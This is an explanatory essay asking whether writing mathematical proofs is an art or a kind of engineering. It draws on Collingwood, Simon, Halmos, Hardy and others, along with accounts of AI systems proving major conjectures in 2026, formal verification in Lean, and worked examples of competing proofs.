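# Is Proof Writing an Art or a Kind of Engineering, and What Does the Answer Mean for Automating Mathematics with AI?

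## How a proof gets written, and what machines can now do

A mathematical proof derives a statement, step by step, from accepted assumptions and statements already proved. Research mathematicians spend much of their working lives producing proofs, but they have never agreed on what kind of work it is. Many call it an art, others talk about it as building, and some do both. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* calls the best proofs "works of art" and later describes them as brick structures with a blueprint. The answer mattered little until 2026, when AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics.

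### Theorems, conjectures and proofs

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers is more than two thousand years old and has a short proof. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) Suppose there were only finitely many primes, so that we could list them all. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a number that, like every whole number above 1, is divisible by some prime. That prime is on the list, so it also divides the product. It must therefore divide the difference between the product and the product plus 1, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so there must be infinitely many primes.

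Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, uses this theorem as the classic example of how mathematicians have presented their results since Euclid, with the definitions first, then the claim, then the deduction. Longer proofs have intermediate statements, called lemmas, each with its own small proof.

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Christina Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) reports that computers had checked the first 12 trillion relevant cases of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how regularly the primes are spread, and that it held in all of them. Mathematicians still counted it as open, because a proof has to cover infinitely many cases. Their caution was justified in 2026, when two conjectures that most experts had expected to be true were disproved. In May an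 OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a case in which the Jacobian conjecture in algebra fails. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have since verified this counterexample.

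Mathematicians also divide their subject by purpose. Pure mathematicians study questions for their own sake, even if people later find uses for the answers, while applied mathematicians use ideas for particular practical ends. The border between the two changes over time. According to Quanta Magazine, problems about finding the best solution among many were once near the centre of pure mathematics. After computer methods arrived in the middle of the twentieth century, proofs in the area tended to become computations, and interest shifted to applications. Most mathematicians would now class such problems as applied mathematics.

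### Informal and formal proofs

The argument about primes above is an informal proof, meaning one that a person writes for human readers and that leaves the routine steps to them. It assumes without proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, and that a number that divides two others also divides their difference. Both facts need their own proofs, which a reader who doubts them has to find. How much a writer may leave out depends on the audience, and a research article can cover in one line a step that would take a student a week to work out.

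A formal proof spells out every step in an exact logical language, so that a computer can check it. Before computers existed, Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* (1910) set out to build mathematics up in symbols from its foundations, and reached "1+1=2" on page 362. Proof assistants, which are programs that check such proofs, made formal proof practical. The one used in most of the events of 2026 is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. A user states a theorem in Lean's language, with an exact definition for every term, and supplies a proof. Lean's core, called the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Users don't have to write every step themselves, because small programs called tactics fill in routine stretches, and Mathlib, a large shared library, holds theorems that other people have already formalised.

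In Mathlib, Euclid's theorem takes roughly this form: for every natural number *n* there is a prime *p* with *n* ≤ *p*. A person has to check that this is equivalent to saying there are infinitely many primes. That is easy here, but for a research problem with a dozen layers of definitions the match may be far from obvious. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about a set of AI proofs from August. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement is the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

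The fullest example of such a check concerns the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 as some 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on four grounds. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement, which was already part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. Several checking programs in different programming languages had accepted the raw proof, and two of these programs have a formal guarantee, assuming set theory, that they accept no invalid proof. Only vetting the statement required mathematical judgement, and people had done that before the proof existed.

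### The five stages of the work

Work on a proof has five stages: choosing the question, finding the idea, writing the argument down, checking it, and explaining it so that others understand it.

Choosing the question can be an achievement by itself. At sixteen, Gauss guessed from the data how many primes there are up to a given size, and later mathematicians turned his guess into the Prime Number Theorem, one of the cornerstones of the subject. Yang-Hui He distinguishes finding interesting problems from finding proofs, and observes that mathematicians play around and build intuition long before they write anything formal. A mathematician may also have the idea for a proof well before writing it out. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes and the equations of physics, compares this with music, citing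 a letter from Mozart to his father about the opera *Idomeneo*: "the composing is finished, but not the writing out."

Writing the argument down means turning the idea into lemmas and deductions. The mathematician is usually fairly sure that a given lemma is true, but proving it can take hours or weeks, often without much creativity. The author then checks the proof, followed by colleagues and journal referees, or a proof assistant checks it. Mathematicians go on explaining the proof for years, in lectures, textbooks and simpler proofs, which is when other people learn a method they can reuse. These stages don't always happen in order, because an author may find a gap while writing the argument down and need another idea.

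"Proof writing" can mean the third stage alone, as in a university course where students learn to set out an argument properly, or it can mean all five stages. Someone who thinks writing a proof down is engineering may seem to disagree with someone who thinks finding the idea is an art, but their views are compatible.

For most of the history of mathematics, one person or a few collaborators took a proof from idea to explanation, so the distinction seldom mattered outside philosophy. With the Riemann proof, the stages were separate. Riemann posed the question, and Alpöge and Claude found the argument in the autumn of 2026. The proof was written as computer code, and there was no paper, as Andreas Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking it took about a day, but the work of explaining it had only begun. Two days after the release, Michael Rubinstein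 of the University of Waterloo had a 265-page working draft of a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems and linked from his web page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements, and he had not yet written out a full proof of any of them that a human reader could follow.

### How AI systems produce proofs

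In principle, a computer could always search for proofs by brute force, but Klainerman explains the limits of this approach. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of a standard logical language, whether it has a proof. Within a fixed formal system, a program can still run through all possible proofs one after another, and it will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end. Even when there is a proof, finding it this way usually takes impractically long, because the number of candidates grows so fast with their length.

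Language models make the search far more selective. They learn patterns from enormous collections of text, including the mathematical literature, and generate new text from them. A model proposes a strategy for a problem, breaks the problem into smaller claims and tries to prove each one. When an attempt fails, it tries another route. Developers run many copies at once as "agents", each working on its own part of the task. Pagel compares this to a research team in which some agents supervise others, compare their progress and abandon dead ends. In September, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one problem, and they needed 88 hours, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

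The resulting text may be wrong, so people or software must check it. For the unit distance result in May, OpenAI privately asked Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt, Will Sawin and other mathematicians to verify the argument, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. By August the company had a more mechanical routine, which it describes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 at its own prices. That month, Anthropic combined the two methods for a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote up the findings as a paper, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined them while Claude and a third member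 of staff produced the Lean version.

Many AI results are published without a formal proof. On 6 October, OpenAI announced the release of hundreds of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Pagel reports that just under half of the results OpenAI has released this year came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues". The model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so most attempts produced nothing that OpenAI chose to publish.

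### What AI systems had proved by early December 2026

Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, Pagel counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. For 2026 she counted thirteen, all solved with AI. They include two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

The first of the two was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that these equations can break down. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved a stronger version, in which nothing outside the fluid drives the breakdown. People had already done much of the preparatory work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were two human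 mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

The October release contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. OpenAI's model proved that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as a very large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method) to tell puzzles where nearly all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. The proof has a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, also lists a direct proof of a result previously known only on the assumption that the conjecture was true. The result concerns finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. A simple method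 always finds a set at most twice as large as necessary, and the proof shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

The second Millennium problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, and this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Four days later, on 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, and mathematicians had been trying to determine it since 1969.

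The latest result came in six papers that OpenAI dated 4 December. Its model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. The function is smooth and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous, but the cube root has a vertical tangent at zero, so it isn't smooth there. Every continuous matching between an exotic sphere and the ordinary sphere fails in some such way.

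OpenAI gave two proofs that such spheres exist, but the Lean version covers only one. The other relies on tools that Kim Morrison, now a Lean developer, developed with two colleagues as a research mathematician. Morrison wrote in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that "very sadly, there is no Lean proof" of this second argument yet, and joked that it might therefore be nonsense. Morrison then opened a public repository for the formalisation and invited people to use their AIs to work on it.

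Until 2026, whether proof writing was an art or a kind of engineering made little practical difference to mathematicians, since people would do the proving either way. Now machines can find, write down and check proofs that the best human specialists had missed. Departments have to decide which stages of the work to teach, funders which to pay for, and doctoral students whether to spend four years on a problem that a company may settle in a weekend. If the point is to have correct proofs, there is little reason to keep people at any stage that a machine does better, but if making the proofs is part of the point, something is lost even when every proof is right. In September, some mathematicians in The Straits Times' report were excited, while others feared that the new systems would weaken human understanding.

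## What would make proof writing an art, and what would make it engineering

Proof writing and bridge building are both arts in the oldest sense of the word. The Latin *ars* meant skill, and the corresponding Greek word is the root of "technology", as the computer scientist Donald Knuth explained in *Computer Programming as an Art* (1974). Medieval universities taught arithmetic, geometry and logic among their seven liberal arts. The modern sense is narrower, and people usually distinguish art from engineering by whether the aim is beauty or usefulness.

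G. H. Hardy's demand that mathematics be beautiful can't settle whether proofs are works of art if engineers prize elegance too, and Knuth's lecture suggests that they do. He meant "art" in the aesthetic sense when he named his books *The Art of Computer Programming*. He still remembered the thrill of reading an elegant program by Stan Poley in 1958, after studying heavy-handed code. He was proudest of a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) that he had written for a computer with only 4,096 words of memory. But he also judged programs by an engineer's criteria. A good program should work correctly, be easy to change, recover well from its users' mistakes and use the machine efficiently. Knuth saw no conflict between the two, and thought that programmers who regard themselves as artists do better work.

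### Art and craft

In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood distinguished art from craft by what the maker knows beforehand. He listed six marks of craft. A craftsman takes steps towards an end that is separate from them, and leaves them behind on reaching it. He plans before he executes. He plans from the end back to the means, then executes from the means to the end. He turns a raw material into a product. He changes the material's form but not its matter. He also depends on other crafts, as a joiner depends on a sawmill. An activity can still be a craft if it lacks some of these marks, but not if it lacks most of them.

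The mark of craft that matters most for proofs is planning. In Collingwood's sense, a craftsman must know precisely what he is going to make, so a joiner with only a rough idea of a table's size doesn't qualify. A work of art can be made without such a plan. A poet making up verses on a walk changes the lines until they are right, and finds out what the poem is about only as it takes shape. A sculptor who plays with clay until it becomes a small dancing figure has also made a work of art.

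Collingwood thought art could be planned. He suspected that only slight works can do without a plan altogether, and that the greatest ones always contain some craft. A jar that a potter makes to order can be both art and craft. The philosopher Roger Scruton thought buildings were a harder case, according to First Things' *Art, Craft, Expression*. Usefulness is part of what an architect is trying to achieve, so on Collingwood's definition architecture has to be a craft. Collingwood could reply that a building is a craft product that may also be art, but then its art has to lie in something other than its usefulness. Proofs raise the same difficulty, because an argument that fails to establish its theorem has failed as a proof, however fine its ideas are.

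### Design as fitting means to a purpose

The standard account of engineering is Herbert Simon's. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) distinguishes the scientist, who asks how things are, from the engineer, who asks how they ought to be in order to attain a goal. To Simon, anyone who plans how to turn an existing situation into a preferred one is designing (quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Herbert Simon*, 2013).

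An engineer has to fit together an artefact's purpose, its make-up, and the environment in which it must work. A sundial tells the time better in Phoenix than in Boston, and not at all in an Arctic winter, while a ship's clock has to keep time on a pitching deck. These constraints usually allow many solutions. To count to a thousand, an engineer could use a wheel with a notch every twenty minutes of arc, which makes 1,080 notches, or ten electrical switches, which have 1,024 combinations. Someone who only needs the count has no reason to prefer either.

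Simon and Collingwood differ on how much the maker knows at the start. Simon counted things as artificial even when people made them without full forethought. His engineer knows what the bridge must carry but may not know yet what it will look like, whereas Collingwood's joiner already knows the table's dimensions. A mathematician who sets out to prove a conjecture is like Simon's engineer, knowing exactly what the proof must establish but perhaps having no idea how it will go. More planning can't close that gap before the work begins, because a complete plan of a proof would already be the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* makes a similar point about poetry, that a poet with a blueprint for a poem would already have composed it.

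### Four tests

These two accounts yield four tests:

- Specification: does somebody fix what the product must be, or do, before it exists?
- Check: can other people establish whether it succeeded, without sharing the maker's taste? A clock keeps time or it doesn't. If a poem leaves its audience cold, Collingwood observed, critics will disagree about whether that makes it a bad poem.
- Interchangeability: if two products both pass the check, can a user swap one for the other and lose nothing?
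- Origin: does the product's value depend on who made it and how?

Pure engineering would give yes, yes, yes and no, and pure art the reverse. Real products are more mixed.

| | Specification | Check | Interchangeability | Origin matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes, if cost and lifespan are equal | No |
| Sonnet | Only the verse form | No | No | Yes |
| Computer program | Usually | Yes | For users, but not for those who maintain it | Rarely |
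| Chess problem | Only the kind of task | Yes | No | Partly |
| Proof | Usually the statement, never the argument | Yes | Only as evidence that the theorem is true | Disputed |

The chess problem is the closest match to a proof. A composer arranges pieces on a board and sets a task, such as checkmate in three moves. Anyone with a chess program can check that the task is possible and that only one first move achieves it, but enthusiasts still think some problems that pass are better than others. Collingwood would have called a chess problem a puzzle, which he classed as a craft because it exists to exercise the intellect, though he accepted that a work of art may also puzzle people. The mathematician Rafe Jones, in *Stern Perfection*, similarly compared proofs to poems in strict form, such as Dylan Thomas's villanelle "Do Not Go Gentle into That Good Night". An exact check therefore doesn't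 make an activity engineering, because it can leave nearly everything people care about undecided.

Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers) show how correct proofs can differ. The usual one is algebraic. Suppose the root were *p*/*q* in lowest terms. Then *p*² = 2*q*², so *p* is even, say *p* = 2*r*. Substituting gives *q*² = 2*r*², so *q* is even too, which contradicts the assumption that *p*/*q* was in lowest terms.

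Tom Apostol published a geometric proof in 2000 that the square root of 2 is irrational. If the root were a ratio of whole numbers, some right-angled triangle would have two equal short sides *a* and a longest side *c*, all whole numbers, and we could take the smallest such triangle. A circle of radius *a* centred at one end of the longest side cuts that side at a distance *c* − *a* from the other end. The tangent at that point cuts off a smaller triangle of the same shape, with short sides *c* − *a* and longest side 2*a* − *c*. These are also whole numbers, which contradicts the choice of the original triangle as the smallest.

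Either proof is enough to show that the root is irrational, and people had known that for over two thousand years when the *American Mathematical Monthly* printed Apostol's proof in 2000. In *Aesthetic Considerations in Mathematics* (2011), the education researcher Nathalie Sinclair takes this as a sign that mathematicians want more than truth. She also cites Gauss, who found six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem in number theory, and thought that new proofs of known results often mattered as much as the original discovery.

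This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of Gauss's reasons was that a new proof often leads to new truths. That is a practical advantage, like a program being easier to change. People who prefer one correct proof to another may only be applying a requirement missing from the specification. The preference is a sign of art only if no such requirement explains it.

The result of the origin test depends on who is meant to benefit from the proof. A reader who wants to know that a theorem is true has no reason to care who proved it, but the person who proved it may. Jones once asked his doctoral adviser how many people closely followed one of the adviser's early interests. The adviser guessed about half a dozen, and added that after a certain point "you're only doing math because it pleases you." If another person or a machine proves the theorem first, the mathematician loses the pleasure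 of finding the proof, even though readers still have it.

### The five stages

The same tests give different answers at different stages of the work.

| | Specification | Check | Interchangeability | Origin matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No | No, only later opinion | No | Partly |
| Finding the idea | Only the goal | Yes, after writing out | No | Disputed |
| Writing it down | Yes, the idea fixes most of it | Yes | Largely | Little |
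| Checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explaining | Only the aim | Only through readers | No | Partly |

Checking a proof is engineering in every respect, and choosing the question is the closest to art. Writing a proof down is mostly engineering, although a badly organised proof can be correct and still almost useless to readers.

Explaining is harder to classify as art or engineering. Collingwood classed instruction as a craft, because a teacher knows what the pupil is supposed to learn. But the only check is whether the pupil understands, and an explanation that works for one reader may fail for another.

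The two views compete most when a mathematician is looking for the idea of a proof. This stage is like engineering in that the goal is fixed and the result either works or doesn't. But the route is open, and the mathematician, like Collingwood's poet, often can't describe it until the end. In the abstract of *In Mathematics, As In Art* (2022), Andrew Granville writes that the artist's vision helps to decide what should be created and the mathematician's insight what can be. That fits this stage well, but it leaves out that mathematicians also have to decide what is worth creating when they choose a question.

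### When the theorem changes during the proof

In the tests so far, the statement stays fixed while people look for a proof. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* that it often changes. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

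The proof that Lakatos discusses goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face, which lowers the count by 1, and stretch the rest flat to get a network in the plane. The network should then give 1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the count doesn't change. Then remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face, so the count stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

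A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the count is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians can narrow the definition of a polyhedron to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos called monster-barring. They can also look for the step in the proof that failed. Removing one face from either solid leaves a surface that can't be stretched flat, so the theorem needs the condition that it can. Or they can widen the definition to include stranger solids and study the count itself. Sinclair notes that the count has become an object in its own right, the Euler characteristic of a surface.

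In this example, trying to prove the theorem showed people what it ought to be, much as Collingwood's poet learns what the poem is about by writing it. Engineers also change specifications when a prototype fails, but they can usually go back to a customer's needs, and mathematicians had no customer who could settle what a polyhedron was. Sinclair reports that critics have attacked Lakatos's wider philosophy of mathematics but that his description of these methods has held up well.

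This applies more to some theorems than to others. The famous conjectures that AI systems settled in 2026 are at the engineering end, because people had fixed their statements years or decades earlier. Those successes are weaker evidence about work in which the definitions are still changing.

### Halmos's architect and draughtsman

Mathematicians who call their subject an art often have the finding stage in mind, and Paul Halmos (1973) said so explicitly in *Mathematics as a Creative Art*. He divided mathematics into "mathology", or pure mathematics, and "mathophysics", or applied mathematics. He called mathology an art rather than a science, and said it was useless. He was more guarded about mathematics as a whole, calling both "mathematics is creative art" and "mathematics is pure logic" wrong but a little right.

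Halmos told his audience that nobody creates mathematics by deduction. Mathematicians make vague guesses, jump to conclusions and become convinced of a result long before they can prove it. Months of work may show only that the chosen method can't succeed, and then the guessing starts again. To prove something about a space with infinitely many dimensions, they will first look at two or three dimensions, or try particular numbers, hoping for an insight they didn't get from the definitions. He called these thought-experiments. Once the insight arrives, he said, writing down the result with its rigorous proof is relatively trivial, "more like the draughtsman's work, not the architect's".

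This matches the stage table fairly well, though "trivial" is too strong for lemmas that take weeks. The comparison with an architect supports the art view less than it seems to. Architects work for clients, on given sites, and their buildings have to stand up under given loads. If Scruton is right, architects don't fit a sharp division between art and craft. The comparison shows that the inventive work comes before the drawing, but this is equally true of designing a bridge.

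Halmos also thought that teams couldn't produce great theorems. He said that inspiration had never descended on a committee, and that a team of little Gausses under a rear admiral would not have found Gauss's theorem about regular polygons. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 counts against this view, since OpenAI had 10,000 agents working on the problem. Dividing a product among specialists and assembling the parts is one of Collingwood's marks of craft. Mathematics has always worked partly this way, because mathematicians use one another's theorems as components, but until 2026 few people imagined manufacturing a major proof like this.

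### Rieger's argument and Tymoczko's

Halmos gave analogies, and the philosopher Adam Rieger (2018), in *The Beautiful Art of Mathematics*, turned analogies like these into an argument. He knew of nobody who had explicitly defended the claim that mathematics is an art philosophically. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. When mathematicians call a theorem or a proof beautiful, they mean it literally. They say such things without irony, and they look for better proofs of theorems that they already know to be true, so the burden is on anyone who thinks they mean something else.
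2. The beauty lies mainly in the content of the theorem or proof, and only a little in the wording. Literature is similar, since much of what is good in *War and Peace* survives translation.
3. The content has to be true, but this doesn't disqualify it. A representational painting also owes part of its value to how truthfully it shows its subject.
4. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of art, and there may be no set of conditions that all works of art and nothing else satisfy. A reasonable way to decide a new case is by its resemblance to clear ones.
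5. Some pure mathematics is beautiful, and resembles painting and literature in these respects, so it is reasonable to call it art.

The philosopher Nick Zangwill objects that we admire a proof solely for how well it does its job. Rieger replies that any two correct proofs of a theorem would then be equally good, and they aren't. This reply works if a proof's only job is to be correct, but it is less effective against someone who thinks proofs should also explain or lead to further results.

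Rieger himself raises a more serious objection. We admire a painting more for its own beauty than for that of the landscape in it, whereas most of the beauty in mathematics seems to belong to the facts. If so, a mathematician who proves a beautiful theorem may be more like a traveller who comes across a fine view than a painter. Arthur Read put the same worry to his audience in *Mathematics as an art*, asking whether mathematicians feel what an artist feels or only what we feel at a beautiful sunset.

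Rieger answers that there is art in choosing which pieces of mathematical reality to display, and that the most valued paintings arguably have beautiful subjects too. This is a fair defence of mathematics as an art, but because it relies on that choice, it gives less support to the idea that proving a given statement is an art.

In 1993 Thomas Tymoczko published a case for treating mathematics as an art. As Sinclair reports it, there are infinitely many true statements that mathematicians could prove, and they prove thousands of new theorems every year, but they can pass on only a few. Physicists can ask which statements describe the physical world, but pure mathematicians have no such filter because all the candidates are true, so someone has to judge which results are important, elegant, trivial or sterile. Critics make such judgements in the arts, so Tymoczko concluded that mathematics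 needs something like art criticism and should regard some of its products as objects of aesthetic enjoyment. According to Breitenbach and Rizza's *Introduction to Special Issue on Aesthetics in Mathematics*, he also held that these judgements help decide which results go into research programmes and books.

Read concluded from the history of geometry that mathematicians choose among infinitely many correct lines of reasoning, with as much freedom as a composer, and that choosing is the basic activity of every artist. Mathematicians had tried for two thousand years to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his others. Then Nikolai Lobachevsky replaced it with the assumption that more than one parallel to a line can pass through the same point, and got a geometry that is consistent if Euclid's is.

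Sinclair asks who Tymoczko's critics would be writing for. An art critic helps the public see what is in a painting, but mathematics has hardly any public, so its makers, critics and audience are nearly the same people. She thinks referees and editors already act as critics, out of public view, when they decide what to publish.

The argument is also incomplete, because it shows that mathematicians need values in order to choose theorems, but not that those values are aesthetic. A government with money for one bridge and ten possible sites also has to choose, and that choice isn't usually considered aesthetic. Mathematicians might choose theorems for their uses, or for how much other mathematics depends on them.

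### Art as what we can't yet teach a computer

Knuth also distinguished art from science by how well we understand a task. He defined science as "knowledge which we understand so well that we can teach it to a computer". He called dealing with anything we don't fully understand an art, so a task moves from art to science when we learn to automate it. By this standard, nearly everything people did in 1974 was an art, including programming. Knuth doubted that machines, given only a specification, would ever fully reach the goal of writing programs better than people.

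Finding proofs may still be an art by Knuth's definition, even though it became partly automatic in 2026. The definition assumes that people have to understand a task before they can hand it to a machine. But language models learned to find proofs from text, and nobody can write down the rules by which they found an argument for the Riemann hypothesis. People understand how to find proofs little better than they did before.

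## What mathematicians call a beautiful proof, and whether they agree

Rieger's case that mathematics is an art starts from the beauty of some theorems and proofs. Breitenbach and Rizza recall Hermann Weyl saying that when he had to choose between the true and the beautiful, he usually chose the beautiful. But mathematicians can use beauty to settle shared questions, such as which of two correct proofs a textbook should print, only if they roughly agree on what is beautiful. Researchers have been testing whether they do since the late 1980s, and the results conflict, partly because the researchers asked the question in different ways.

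### Hardy's criteria

The best-known account comes from the English number theorist G. H. Hardy. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, Hardy (1940) compared mathematicians with painters and poets because all of them make patterns. He called beauty the first test and wrote that "there is no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics." He treated seriousness as a separate requirement.

A theorem is serious in Hardy's sense if it connects significant ideas, which are naturally linked to a large body of other mathematics. Such ideas are general, so they turn up in the proofs of many different theorems, and they are also deep. Hardy pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the harder ones usually lower down. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses nothing deeper than divisibility, but estimating how many primes there are below a given number takes tools from much lower layers.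 Hardy's example of a theorem that isn't serious is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). He thought it suited a puzzle column because neither the fact nor its proof leads to anything more general.

Hardy named three qualities of a beautiful proof. It is unexpected, because the argument takes an odd form. It is inevitable, because the reader can't escape the conclusion. And it is economical, because its tools look childishly simple beside the result and one line of attack is enough. He disliked proofs by cases, which he called "one of the duller forms of mathematical argument". His two models were Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and the algebraic proof that the square root of 2 is irrational.

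Hardy ranked chess problems lower. He called them the hymn-tunes of mathematics, and they are surprising and waste no pieces, but their ideas have no consequences outside chess. A good chess problem also needs many variations, each with its own reply, and Hardy disliked proofs that split into many cases in this way.

Hardy offered these ideas as a few disjointed remarks, and his two demands overlap. He thought a theorem's beauty depends a great deal on its seriousness, and *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) lists all his qualities together as six criteria for beauty. Unexpectedness is also awkward as a lasting standard, since a proof can't surprise a reader who already knows it, at least in the ordinary sense. Hardy must have meant something that survives rereading, because he said two thousand years had not put a wrinkle on either of his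 examples.

### Whether a proof fits its theorem

Mathematicians sometimes feel that one proof of a theorem is right and that another, just as valid, is the wrong kind of argument. Raman-Sundström and Öhman (2016), in *Mathematical Fit*, tried to spell out this feeling. They worked through about twenty proofs with a group of mathematicians at Umeå University in Sweden and arrived at six criteria:

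- Coherence: the proof uses the same terms as the theorem.
- Specificity: the main tool goes beyond brute force and has just the power that the job needs.
- Level of detail: the proof gives its readers the steps they need and leaves out those they don't.
- Transparency: readers can see how the argument works, and no step comes out of nowhere.
- Generality: the idea also proves a wider class of theorems.
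- Connectedness: the idea resembles ideas in the proofs of other theorems.

Coherence and specificity describe how a proof relates to its theorem, level of detail and transparency describe how it relates to its reader, and generality and connectedness describe how it relates to the rest of mathematics.

One of their examples is another proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof uses base 3, which has only the digits 0, 1 and 2. In base 3, the last non-zero digit of any square number is 1. If the root were a fraction *p*/*q*, then *p*² would equal 2*q*². But the last non-zero digit of *p*² is 1 and that of 2*q*² is 2, so they can't be equal.

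The argument is correct and very short, but Raman-Sundström and Öhman thought it fit the theorem poorly. The theorem has nothing to do with base 3, so the choice of base looks like a trick that happens to work. The trick fails for the square root of 19, because 19 is 201 in base 3 and so also ends in 1. They preferred a proof from prime factors. Every prime appears an even number of times in the factorization of a square, so 2 appears an even number of times in *p*² and an odd number of times in 2*q*², and the two can't be equal. The same idea works for the square root of any prime.

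The base-3 proof would do better on Hardy's three qualities, because it is surprising, brief and inescapable. The two accounts therefore conflict, since a step that delights one reader because it is unexpected may seem to another to come out of nowhere. Raman-Sundström and Öhman don't equate fit with beauty or with value, and they accept that novelty can make a cumbersome proof preferable to a well-known elegant one. In 2009 Jason Zimba proved Pythagoras's theorem using trigonometry, which people had long thought impossible without circular reasoning. Raman-Sundström and Öhman called his proof remarkable, although it fails four of their six criteria.

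### One question and two proofs

A hundred players enter a knockout tournament. The loser of each game goes out, and there are no draws. How many games does it take to find the champion?

The obvious method is to count round by round. A hundred players play 50 games, and the 50 winners play 25. One of the remaining 25 players has to sit out, so 12 games leave 13 players. One of the 13 sits out, and six games leave seven. One of the seven sits out, and three games leave four. Two games then leave two players, who play the final. The total is 50 + 25 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 99.

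The other method is to count the losers. Each game eliminates exactly one player. All 99 players other than the champion must be eliminated, so the tournament takes 99 games.

Both proofs are correct and give the same answer, and a proof assistant would accept a formal version of either. An organiser who needs to know how many referees to hire can use either one. But the proofs differ a good deal by the criteria for beauty and fit.

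| Criterion | Counting rounds | Counting losers |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpectedness | No | Yes, at first meeting |
| Inevitability | Each step is forced, but the total looks like luck | Yes |
| Economy | No: seven rounds, with a player sitting out in three | Yes: one idea |
| Seriousness | No | Little: the idea is general, the theorem is a puzzle |
| Coherence | Partly: it brings in rounds, which the question doesn't mention | Yes |
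| Specificity | No, it is direct calculation | Yes |
| Level of detail | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes |
| Generality | No | Yes |
| Connectedness | Weak | Yes |

The difference in generality shows when the question changes. With 1,000 players, counting losers gives 999 immediately, while counting rounds means starting again. If organisers let 28 of the 100 players skip the first round, so that 64 remain for the second, the rounds have 36, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 games. The total is again 99, which looks like a coincidence to someone adding up rounds.

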